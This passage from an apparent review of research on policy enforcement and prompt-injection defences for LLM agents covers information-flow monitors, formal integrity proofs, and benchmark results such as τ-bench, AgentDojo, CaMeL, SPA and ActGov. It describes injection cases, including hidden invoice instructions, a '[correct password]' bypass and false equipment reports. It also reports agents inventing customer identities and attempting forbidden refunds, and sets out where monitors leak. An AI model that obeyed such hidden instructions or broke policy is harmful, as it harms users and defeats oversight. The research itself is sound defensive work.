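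The theorem takes the list of simple actions as given, but the software that produces this list has not been proved correct. If Tether failed to detect that a command had read a secret file, the list would omit the leak and pass the policy check. Sistla and colleagues tested this step in two ways. They generated sequences of file operations with known results, carried them out by many different methods, and compared Tether's output with those results. They also had a model attack the system on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps, such as in the handling of hard links, which give one file a second name. The tests make an undiscovered gap less likely but can't rule one out. The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy working correctly.

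When Tether can't tell whether data moved from one place to another, it treats the data as having moved. If a script reads one file and writes another, the second file gets the first one's label even if the script copied nothing. A text search over the whole disk counts as reading every secret file on it, so Tether then blocks further actions. Such searches caused 17 of the 74 false alarms in the researchers' experiments.

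On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. These figures leave out runs with background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not analyse in detail. The researchers also refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so the false alarm rate could be higher elsewhere. Tether can't stop an agent from writing a deliberate bug into a file it is allowed to edit, because the edit breaks no rule about where data may go.

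### Comparing an agent with one that can't be hijacked

All of these proofs require someone to write down what is forbidden. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same monitor and reads the same kinds of documents, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can make it do only what the reference would also do, given the same trusted inputs and some document of the attacker's choice.

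Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Dongol considers what happens if the agent obeys various instructions hidden in the invoice:

- An instruction to change the payee to Mallory is acceptable under this standard. The attacker could have written an invoice that simply named Mallory as the payee, and the reference would have paid it.
- An instruction to pay Mallory an extra £1,000 is a violation, since no invoice makes the reference pay twice.
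- An instruction to delete Bob's email is a violation, since the reference never deletes anything in this task.

The first verdict holds, though it may look wrong, because obeying the instruction gave the attacker no new power. The plan already pays whoever the invoice names. A company that doesn't want this needs a check on payees, whether or not its model can be fooled.

The main theorem is that an agent has relative integrity if the monitor withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and nothing restores those tools afterwards. This holds whatever the agent's plan is and however readily its model obeys hidden instructions. The proof follows the agent and the reference step by step. When the agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it, so the reference can wait and the two continue together. Dongol checked the proof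 in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean.

This protection also stops an agent from paying legitimate invoices, because the agent has to read an invoice before paying it, and reading it removes the payment tool. A list of approved payees is less restrictive. It stops payments to Mallory, but a hidden instruction could still make the agent pay a listed supplier twice.

Dongol also proved verdicts for small models of common defences. Each verdict below applies to one example agent, and another agent with the same defence might do better or worse.

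| Defence | Stops hijacked actions? | Stops leaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw risky tools before reading untrusted text | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw them afterwards | No | No |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No |
| Let the agent fetch only one approved web address | No | Yes |
| Ask the user to approve the use of a tool | No | No |
| Ask the user to approve the exact call | Yes | Yes |
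| Give untrusted text to a second model that has no tools | Yes | No |
| The same, but never send answers derived from secrets | Yes | Yes |

Giving a tool general approval fails because a call triggered by a hidden instruction can use the approval before the planned call does. The result for approving exact calls assumes that the model eventually stops obeying hidden instructions. Marking untrusted text fails in the proofs because they allow for a model that obeys hidden instructions anyway. Marking may often work with a real model, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

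A defence can also pass separate tests for hijacking and leaks and still be unsafe. In one example, a support desk uses a model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential. An attacker writes "you have verified me", and the model returns yes. An honest customer could have received the same reply, so there is no new action. The attacker could already test guesses at the credential by emailing the reference agent, so that kind of leak isn't new either. But with the real agent, the same email unlocks every customer's order details, which no single email could do with the reference agent.

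Dongol therefore defines a stricter property, which requires the same runs of the reference to account for both the actions and the leak. The support desk meets it only if the model never accepts one email for two different credentials. This is hard for a model to guarantee. In recorded rounds of Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack each other's prompts, the text "[correct password]" got past 43 defences. The fix is to have the model extract the credential from the email and ordinary code compare it with the right one.

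These results apply to agents whose plan is fixed before they read any untrusted text, and they don't cover mistakes in the plan itself. For example, an agent that also paid Mallory every time it paid an invoice, whatever the invoice contained, would have relative integrity, because the attacker's text didn't affect what it did.

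## Experiments on rule-following and task success

A monitor can only block actions, so researchers have to measure separately how often governed agents still finish their work. Their results appear to conflict.

### Three measures of success

An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly. The safe success rate counts only successes in which the agent broke no rules, and the unsafe success rate counts only those in which it broke at least one. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 55 of those 60, its success rate is 60%, its safe success rate is 5% and its unsafe success rate is 55%. None of these rates covers violations in the 40 failed tasks, so a failure in which the agent cancels a stranger's flight scores the same as a harmless one.

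Several of the experiments use the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) or its successor, τ²-bench. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. At the end, software compares the database with the state it should be in. The score doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so an agent that changes the right flight without checking who is asking still gets full marks. To measure the safe success rate, researchers have to check for violations separately.

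Yao and colleagues also proposed measuring reliability by pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in fewer than half of single attempts, and its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25%. *FraudBench* (2026) explains that the customer in τ²-bench also has tools, so some tasks require the agent to talk the customer through a step.

### The Verifier Tax

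*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured all three rates on τ-bench with two small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the Chinese GLM-4-9B. It compared three designs. In the simplest, every tool call runs immediately. In the second, the same model works under separate prompts as a planner that chooses the next step, an actor that writes the tool call, and a verifier that approves or rejects it. The third adds the company's rules to the verifier's prompt. After a rejection, the actor reads the reason and tries again. After three rejections in a row, the software runs the last proposed call anyway.

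The researchers ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times with each combination of model and design, for a total of 2,970 runs, or "episodes". A script searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing data before checking the customer's identity, acting without the customer's explicit consent, and using made-up identifiers. Each cell below gives the success rate followed by the safe success rate, in percent.

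| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier without the rules | Verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

In the abstract, Sah and colleagues contrast these low safe success rates with a verifier that intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. Their introduction and conclusion refer to 94% of episodes, but they define the figure by counting proposed actions, so an agent that proposes the same forbidden call three times adds three interceptions, even if the software then runs the call.

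Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any row of the table. The overall success rate changed by less than four percentage points in either direction. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion, suggested by the contrast, that blocking actions keeps agents from finishing safely.

A more likely explanation for the low rates is that the verifier's prompt required it to approve the most common violation. In one retail run without a verifier, the customer hesitated to share personal details, and GPT-OSS-20B looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 instead. The researchers report that the lookup tool accepted this and the agent completed the task. They found made-up identifiers in 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. But under the verifier's prompt, tools that search for a customer's ID "MUST be APPROVED", so the verifier would have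 approved the search for John Doe. The 94% interception rate presumably describes other violations.

The script may also have counted too many violations. The researchers define a made-up identifier as one "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Read literally, this would include a reservation number that the customer typed correctly, because the agent didn't get it from the database. The researchers checked the script's labels with GPT-OSS-20B, which was also one of the two models they were testing.

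They also report low recovery rates, meaning the share of runs with at least one rejection or tool error that still succeeded. For GPT-OSS-20B with the rules in the verifier's prompt, the rate was 21% on airline tasks, close to the agent's 23% success rate across all its airline runs. Across both verifier designs, runs with neither rejections nor tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with only rejections succeeded 18.7% of the time. The near-zero recovery rate they report for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks is based on three rejections.

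Recovery sometimes worked as intended. In one airline run, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and asked for a full refund. The agent was about to cancel the reservation, but the verifier flagged that it was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance. The agent explained the policy, kept to it when the customer insisted, and passed the case to a human.

The evidence about model usage is clearer. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the simplest design. Part of the increase comes from the planner, which the simplest design also lacks, so adding a verifier alone should increase usage less.

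The experiment has other limits. A verifier that is the same model as the actor may miss the same problems. The experiment also ran proposals after three rejections, which would be indefensible in a real company but hardly affected these results. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and counting those runs as failures changed one success rate by 0.3 points. More importantly, neither model completed 30% of the tasks in any design. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better.

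### Four small checks in code

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that enforcement raised task success on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. In these tasks, the tool for cancelling a reservation works whether or not the policy allows the cancellation. If the agent misapplies the policy, the database ends up wrong and no error appears. With GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

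The researchers added four checks in ordinary code, which they call gates. The first allows a cancellation only if the fare, booking time, insurance and flown segments make the reservation eligible. The second checks baggage charges, the third prevents changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth requires the agent to have read a record before changing it. When a gate rejects a call, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

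The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs per condition, and a repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by five points, which could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, with pass^5 rising from 8% to 26%.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. The researchers compared the calls each gate blocked with the benchmark's reference solutions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, although it was also ordinary, deterministic code.

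The cancellation gate was especially useful when customers lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 without it, because the gate checks the reservation rather than the customer's claims. But agents did not always find a correct action after the system blocked a bad tool call. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

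With GPT-5.2, the same gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is less certain because the researchers did not repeat the experiment and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

The 42.0% success rate may include runs that broke rules the gates don't check, such as the one requiring the customer's consent, because the gates cover four rules and the score depends on the final database. Reddy and colleagues used the same 50 tasks to write and test the gates. They didn't test whether stressing the four rules in the prompt would work as well, or how much of the gain came from the reasons given with each rejection. If a gate crashes, it lets the action through.

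In the retail part of the benchmark, the shop's tools already reject most forbidden calls, and gates didn't help. On eight tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a gate block corrected calls.

### Replacing a forbidden call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that has the model write a different tool call when the first is forbidden. One of its rules for τ-bench requires the agent to look up the customer by email before reading an order, and the result must match the order's owner. When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and turns the record and the rules into a logical formula. A program called a solver then checks whether the formula can be true.

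If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it without running it and asks for another. With open models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call while the model is still writing and make the same choice less likely. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so with their models Agent-C requests a new reply. If the model produces no permitted call within a set number of attempts, the agent gets an error message.

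The researchers use "utility" to mean the share of tasks completed successfully while following the policy, which corresponds to the safe success rate. Utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Compliance rose to 100% for both models, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5.

Without Agent-C, even these models sometimes broke rules in their prompt. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money there. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

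As with Soteria's monitor, perfect compliance is unsurprising if the researchers counted only violations of the enforced rules. Those rules may also differ slightly from the shop's policy. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card, while the formal version accepts the original method or any payment ID containing "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks that the card belongs to the customer, a refund to someone else's gift card would count as compliant.

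Kamath and colleagues also compared several kinds of enforcement on the same retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, an open model. Without enforcement, the model's safe success rate was 25.5%. DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge the agent's output, lowered the rate to 9.6%. AgentSpec, which applies coded rules, raised it to 37.4%, and Agent-C raised it to 53.3%.

### Why the results differ

Newer results only partly fit the pattern this comparison might suggest, in which checks made by code help and checks made by models hurt. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested three kinds of enforcement in *PolicyGuide*, using τ²-bench with GPT-5.4. ToolGuard checks tool calls with code, and PolicyGuard checks them with a language model. PolicyGuide, the researchers' own system, also uses a language model but acts earlier. It turns the policy into a chart of steps, finds the first unfinished step each time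 the customer writes, and prompts the agent to do it next. The table gives success rates on single attempts at the airline tasks.

| System | All tasks | Tasks where the agent must refuse | Tasks where the agent must make a permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 64.0% | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard (code) | 57.5% | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard (model) | 71.0% | 100.0% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide (model) | 77.5% | 97.9% | 58.7% |

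ToolGuard improved refusals but halved the rate of permitted changes, presumably because it blocked some of them. ToolGuard looks better when success requires completing a task in all four attempts, with a rate of 52% against 46% without enforcement.

Together, the studies suggest that a check's effect on task success depends less on whether code or a model performs it than on several other design features.

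Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. When an agent makes a forbidden cancellation in Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the database is wrong and the task has already failed, so blocking the call can only help the score. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, an agent that invents a customer's identity can still leave the database correct. Blocking that lookup would turn a success into a failure unless the agent then got the details properly.

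A check also has to catch the violations that agents commit without blocking permitted actions. The cancellation gate caught a frequent mistake and was always right. Sah and colleagues' verifier, however, was told to approve the lookups in which agents invented identities, and the baggage gate mostly blocked correct calls.

What the agent learns from a rejection also matters. Kang and colleagues tested this by giving their verifier the plain policy text instead of the chart. On 40 telephone-support tasks, which require long procedures in a fixed order, pass^4 was 25% without enforcement, 35% with the plain text and 67.5% with the chart. But PolicyGuide gives a weaker guarantee than Agent-C. It removes the first unauthorised change after each customer message and explains what is missing, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it.

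Finally, the agent has to be capable enough to recover after an action is blocked. The models in *The Verifier Tax* rarely completed a task even when nothing was blocked. No experiment has varied all these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### When a rule in the prompt backfires

Adding rules to the prompt reduced violations in Wu and Gong's tests of file sharing, but it doesn't always. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to plan responses to 200 real security incidents at a financial company. The models chose from five actions, such as collecting evidence or cutting a computer off from the network, and none of the proposed actions were carried out. Each model planned every incident once with the company's rules in the prompt and once without, for a total of 800 plans.

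With the rules, the share of plans that contained a violation fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Barbieri and colleagues don't know why Claude's share rose. Most of the violations were proposals to restore a computer to service without approval. One of the rules requires collecting evidence before restoring a computer, and perhaps mentioning restoration made Claude more likely to include it in its plans.

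A program then checked all the plans and removed 466 unapproved actions. No plan lost an action that the company's analysts had also taken, so the researchers conclude that the check did not make the plans less useful. However, the program removed 431 restorations and 35 disconnections, exactly the numbers that the models had proposed and the analysts had not taken. Removing those actions couldn't have reduced the overlap with the analysts' plans.

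Whether these were violations is also debatable. The models were writing suggestions for an analyst to review, and suggesting an action that needs approval is a normal way to ask for it. In practice, a company would probably keep the action in the plan and send it to an approval gate. The researchers tried this too, and the plans then contained more actions that the analysts had not taken. Only the two approval rules applied in the 800 plans, so the experiment provides no evidence about the other two, which concern required steps and their order.

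### Acting before the facts are in

A correct result can also hide an agent's guess. Suppose a customer reports a duplicate charge, and the agent looks up one charge, assumes the second is identical, and refunds the second. The refund may be right even though the agent never checked that charge.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built SafeActBench to detect such cases, using 656 tasks in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. For each interactive task, the researchers listed the facts an agent must establish before it acts. Ordinary code checks whether the agent obtained each fact, about the right item, in time. The researchers tested five 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two versions of the software that runs the agent.

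In tasks that required a single action, agents acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. When they established the facts first, they acted correctly in 93% to 100% of runs in nine of the ten configurations and 83% in the tenth. In tasks where they should have investigated and then done nothing, agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs.

The models were much better at judging an action than at preparing one. When asked whether to allow, block or postpone a proposed action, they were right 78% to 98% of the time. Three configurations handled the same cases in both forms, and each judged at least 95% correctly but completed at most 52% when it had to gather the facts and act. This is mildly encouraging for designs in which one model reviews another's actions, if the reviewer gets the facts.

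In a further test on 43 tasks, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. Agents based on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models still acted in about half of the runs. A warning in the prompt that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Oddly, the agents acted less often when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, perhaps because this drew attention to the record's absence. The claim reduced the number of tasks in which the DeepSeek agent acted from 23 to 6.

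The agents never saw the list of required facts, so some of their early actions may have been reasonable guesses about what the company wanted checked. A company could enforce such a list in code, as Agent-C does for identity checks, but Lin and colleagues did not test any enforcement. The gate that required GPT-4o-mini to read a record before changing it is a simple form of such enforcement, and 20 of the gate's 90 rejections blocked a correct change.

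### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies. They searched six databases from 20 to 29 May 2026 and found 89 records. Removing duplicates left 71, of which they excluded 33 as irrelevant or inaccessible. The studies used measures too different to combine statistically, so the reviewers summarised the findings in words.

They then rated their nine main conclusions with GRADE, a scheme from medicine with four levels of certainty: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. In their version, each conclusion starts at High and drops one level for each of four problems: weak studies, conflicting results, test settings unlike real use, and too little data. The two rated Moderate were that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that models usually produce valid syntax when they translate rules into temporal logic. The other seven got Very Low, which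 means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

Even these ratings may be too high. Observational studies start at Low under GRADE's guidelines, and the reviewers suggest that stricter readers lower every rating by one level.

One of the Very Low conclusions is that enforcement reduces the safe success rate. It is based only on *The Verifier Tax*, where enforcement didn't reduce that rate for either model. The reviewers also write that the agents found other unsafe routes after being blocked, but agents without a verifier had safe success rates just as close to zero. This conclusion doesn't give companies a good reason to reject enforcement.

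The review also found little data on delays. Of the six enforcement systems whose overhead the reviewers compared, only AgentSpec had a measured time, a few milliseconds per rule. None of the 38 studies reported how much longer a whole task takes with enforcement. The token counts in *The Verifier Tax* give some idea of cost, but a company can't use them to estimate how long a customer will wait.

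A single reviewer chose the review's studies and kept no list of the papers excluded. In September 2026, three of the authors repeated the search and independently screened the titles and abstracts of the 37 records it returned. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). But all three accepted 11 papers that the review had missed, ten of them available before the original search, and all three rejected three papers that the review includes. The new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies.

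Because the main search ended in May 2026, the review also leaves out later work such as PolicyGuide and SafeActBench. The reviewers added four studies as background from an informal search in August, without changing any ratings.

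## Experiments with hostile instructions in an agent's data

In most of the experiments so far, agents broke rules by mistake. With prompt injection, an attacker chooses what the agent does wrong by placing instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read.

Checks outside the model have their clearest advantage against hostile instructions in data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data, because both reach them as text. Training can make a model ignore hidden instructions more often, but an attacker can keep rewording them until one version works. The US standards agency NIST reports that an upgraded version of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted known attacks much better, but the attack success rate rose dramatically when testers developed new attacks for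 it. Rewording an instruction has no effect on a program that only compares a payment with a list of approved accounts.

### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Several of the experiments below use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Each task is paired with every goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 test cases, and the four settings together give 629.

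The benchmark plants the attacker's instructions in data that the agent needs for its task. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated inboxes and accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because the same instructions might fool it. They report three rates:

- **Useful work without an attack:** the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.
- **Useful work under attack:** the share of test cases in which the agent still completes the user's task.
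- **Attack success:** the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

Papers define these measures differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count useful work under attack only if the run has no harmful side effects. In *SecOPD* (2026), a run in which the agent pays both the bill and the attacker counts as both useful work and a successful attack. A newer version of the benchmark has 949 test cases, which also makes results from different papers harder to compare.

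In 2024, the models tested completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the data. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too.

### One request through CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted data. Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

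A planner model sees only the user's words. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_second_model("Which address is Bob's?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and tags `message` as untrusted, because an outsider may have written it.
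2. It passes the email to a second model that has no tools and must return an email address. It tags `address` as derived from the email.
3. Before sending anything, it checks the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the system can ask the user or refuse.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's whole inbox. These instructions never reach the planner, so the program has no forwarding step. The second model may follow them, but it has no tools, so it can at most return the wrong address, which the check in step 3 is meant to catch.

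That check fixes a gap in the design Willison proposed in 2023, which had the same two models but didn't track where values came from. An attacker could change the address without changing the plan. This hardly matters for a meeting reminder, but the same trick could send a confidential document to a stranger. CaMeL's tags also record who may read each value, so a policy can block a private document from going to a trusted colleague who has no right to see it.

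### What CaMeL costs

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its original tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's figure at 67%.

*CaMeLoT* reports a lower result from a 2026 rerun of CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, in which CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 of the others, the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planner might fix. In another 17, both CaMeL and the paper's own system blocked the plan, which only stopped legitimate work because there were no attacks to prevent.

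CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to writing a program for each task, rewriting it after errors, and calling the second model to read untrusted text.

Tallam and Miller, who work at SentinelAI, add that CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker who tricks the user into entering a harmful request gets past it. CaMeL also doesn't inspect what the agent tells the user. If a summary repeats a hidden instruction, a person may carry it out. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, says that prompt injection is not fully solved and that users have to write and maintain the policies.

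### Invoices that wait until Tuesday

CaMeL's example ends when the email goes out, but many agents keep data for later requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and remember the details. An attacker has put a false bank account and a hidden instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay it. If the planner reads the stored invoice, it may follow the hidden instruction. Even if the planner doesn't follow it, a correct plan may still pay the false account.

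SPA's planner writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs. It receives a description of each stored item, such as "details of Monday's invoice", but never the item's contents. Each item also has two labels, one for how confidential it is and one for how trustworthy.

Software checks these labels throughout the plan. A value made from several others gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them, so summarising an untrusted email gives an untrusted summary. If an untrusted value decides whether a step runs, that step becomes untrusted too. Every tool has a minimum trust level and a maximum confidentiality level for its inputs. SPA rejects any plan that violates these limits and, unlike *CaMeLoT*, doesn't have the planner repair it.

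If the payment tool accepts only trusted inputs, SPA will refuse Tuesday's payment even if the invoice is genuine, because the account number came from outside. Girrens and Wang's results show how often this kind of refusal occurs. They tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 949 attack cases and on a version that splits each task into several requests.

| Test | Protection | Useful work without an attack | Useful work under attack | Attack success |
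|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Planning first | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | Planning first, with labels | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Planning first | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | Planning first, with labels | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |

On single requests, the labels prevented four successful attacks out of 949 and reduced useful work by 24 percentage points. The 0.2% in the last row seems to be a scoring error. It corresponds to two runs, and the researchers report two "successes" in which SPA had already rejected the plan.

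The test hardly exercised the threat that the labels address, which may be why their benefit in this table looks small relative to their drawbacks. When the researchers removed the labels and let the planner read the stored contents, attacks succeeded in only 0.6% of cases. They acknowledge that the benchmark's attack is a weak test of instructions meant to take effect during a later request. They also didn't test an undefended agent, so it is unclear how many attacks would have worked against this model without any defenses.

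Some of the lost work may be recoverable. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields and raising a value's trust level after an explicit check. For example, software could compare the account on the invoice with the one in the company's vendor table and mark the invoice's account as trusted if they match.

### Policies that a model writes and a solver checks

CaMeL and SPA have difficulty when an agent can't know its next step until it reads something. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change its plan freely and checks each tool call instead.

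A model drafts the policies from descriptions of the tools, normal runs and attacks that earlier drafts missed. The policies refer only to a fixed list of facts about a tool call, such as whether the task needs the tool, where an argument came from and whether the destination is trusted. Each fact has a few possible values. Z3, a solver like the one in Agent-C, searches for a combination of values for which the policies allow a call that a safety condition forbids.

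One condition might be that the agent must never send data to an untrusted destination because of something it read in an outside document. If Z3 finds a combination that breaks this or any other condition, the model revises the policies. If Z3 finds none, an administrator reviews the policies and the software freezes them. Ordinary code then applies them to each call.

ActGov has the same weakness as VeriGuard. A hidden instruction could mislead the model that supplies some of the facts during the run, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source.

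For the main test, GPT-5.5 drafted the policies over ten rounds with human review. The researchers used half of the attack cases from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks, to develop the policies and tested on the other half. The table gives their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent. Progent, another system in the comparison, restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments.

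| Defence | AgentDojo: useful work without an attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: useful work without an attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across the four models tested, ActGov reduced useful work by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and by 0 to 17 on AgentDyn. With ActGov, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn. The undefended agents already resisted most attacks, so these results don't show how ActGov would handle stronger ones.

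CaMeL's scores are far below its original 77%, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues adapted it themselves. Its complete failure on AgentDyn is less surprising, because tasks there often require the agent to act on details it finds in outside text.

ActGov's results on AgentDyn may overstate its performance. The published task completion rates fit fractions of 60, and the benchmark has exactly 60 user tasks, so the test probably included tasks from the half used to write the policies. The policies did badly on unfamiliar tasks. The agent completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks with policies written for AgentDojo, and 22.4% of AgentDojo's tasks with policies written for AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded in either case, but mostly because the policies blocked so much. A company that adds new tools would probably have to rebuild its policies.

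Human review may also have helped. Smaller tests left it out, but they also used less data and fewer rounds. In those tests, useful work on AgentDyn ranged from 28% to 53%, depending on which model wrote the policies.

### Harm that the policy permits

Aljumaily and colleagues compared several kinds of defence on 13 tasks they wrote, some involving industrial equipment. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attacks for each defence. The strongest monitor allows only the actions the current task needs and blocks outgoing messages after the agent reads confidential data.

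Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 50% | 86% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 59% | 55% / 100% |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a model as detector | 10% / 37% | 0% / 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% / 78% | 67% / 99% |
| Strict checks on arguments | 9% / 68% | 22% / 95% |
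| Permissions for the current task | 1% / 71% | 8% / 99% |
| Task permissions, marking and detector | 0% / 44% | 0% / 100% |

With task permissions, the models still tried to carry out the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks. The monitor let through 2 of 156 with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger one. It did not reduce useful work, and the smaller model completed more tasks because the monitor stopped it from taking unauthorised actions of its own.

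All 14 successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent writes a report on the pressure in some equipment. The hidden instruction made the agent report something false, and the monitor allowed it because writing the report was the agent's job. If the 156 attacks were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task had 12, and all 12 attacks on the pressure report worked with the larger model. The average success rate of 8% would then come entirely from one task that had no protection.

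The larger model let more attacks through because it obeyed that instruction more often. The monitor limited which kind of harm was still possible, but how often that harm happened depended on the model's behaviour. Narrower permissions wouldn't help, since the agent needs to write the report. The same problem arises when an agent is allowed to email a customer and an attacker gets it to include a harmful link.

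As in the test of Soteria's monitor, the low rates on the other tasks were almost guaranteed, because the same list of authorised actions both set the permissions and defined the violations. The scoring also counted a false report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it probably missed some that were worded differently.

### Why approval requests need a limit

A person could review actions that the policy can't judge, but an attacker can exploit that too. If a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* requests gets through is

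*1 − 0.9ⁿ*

This is 10% for one request, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Tired reviewers would do worse.

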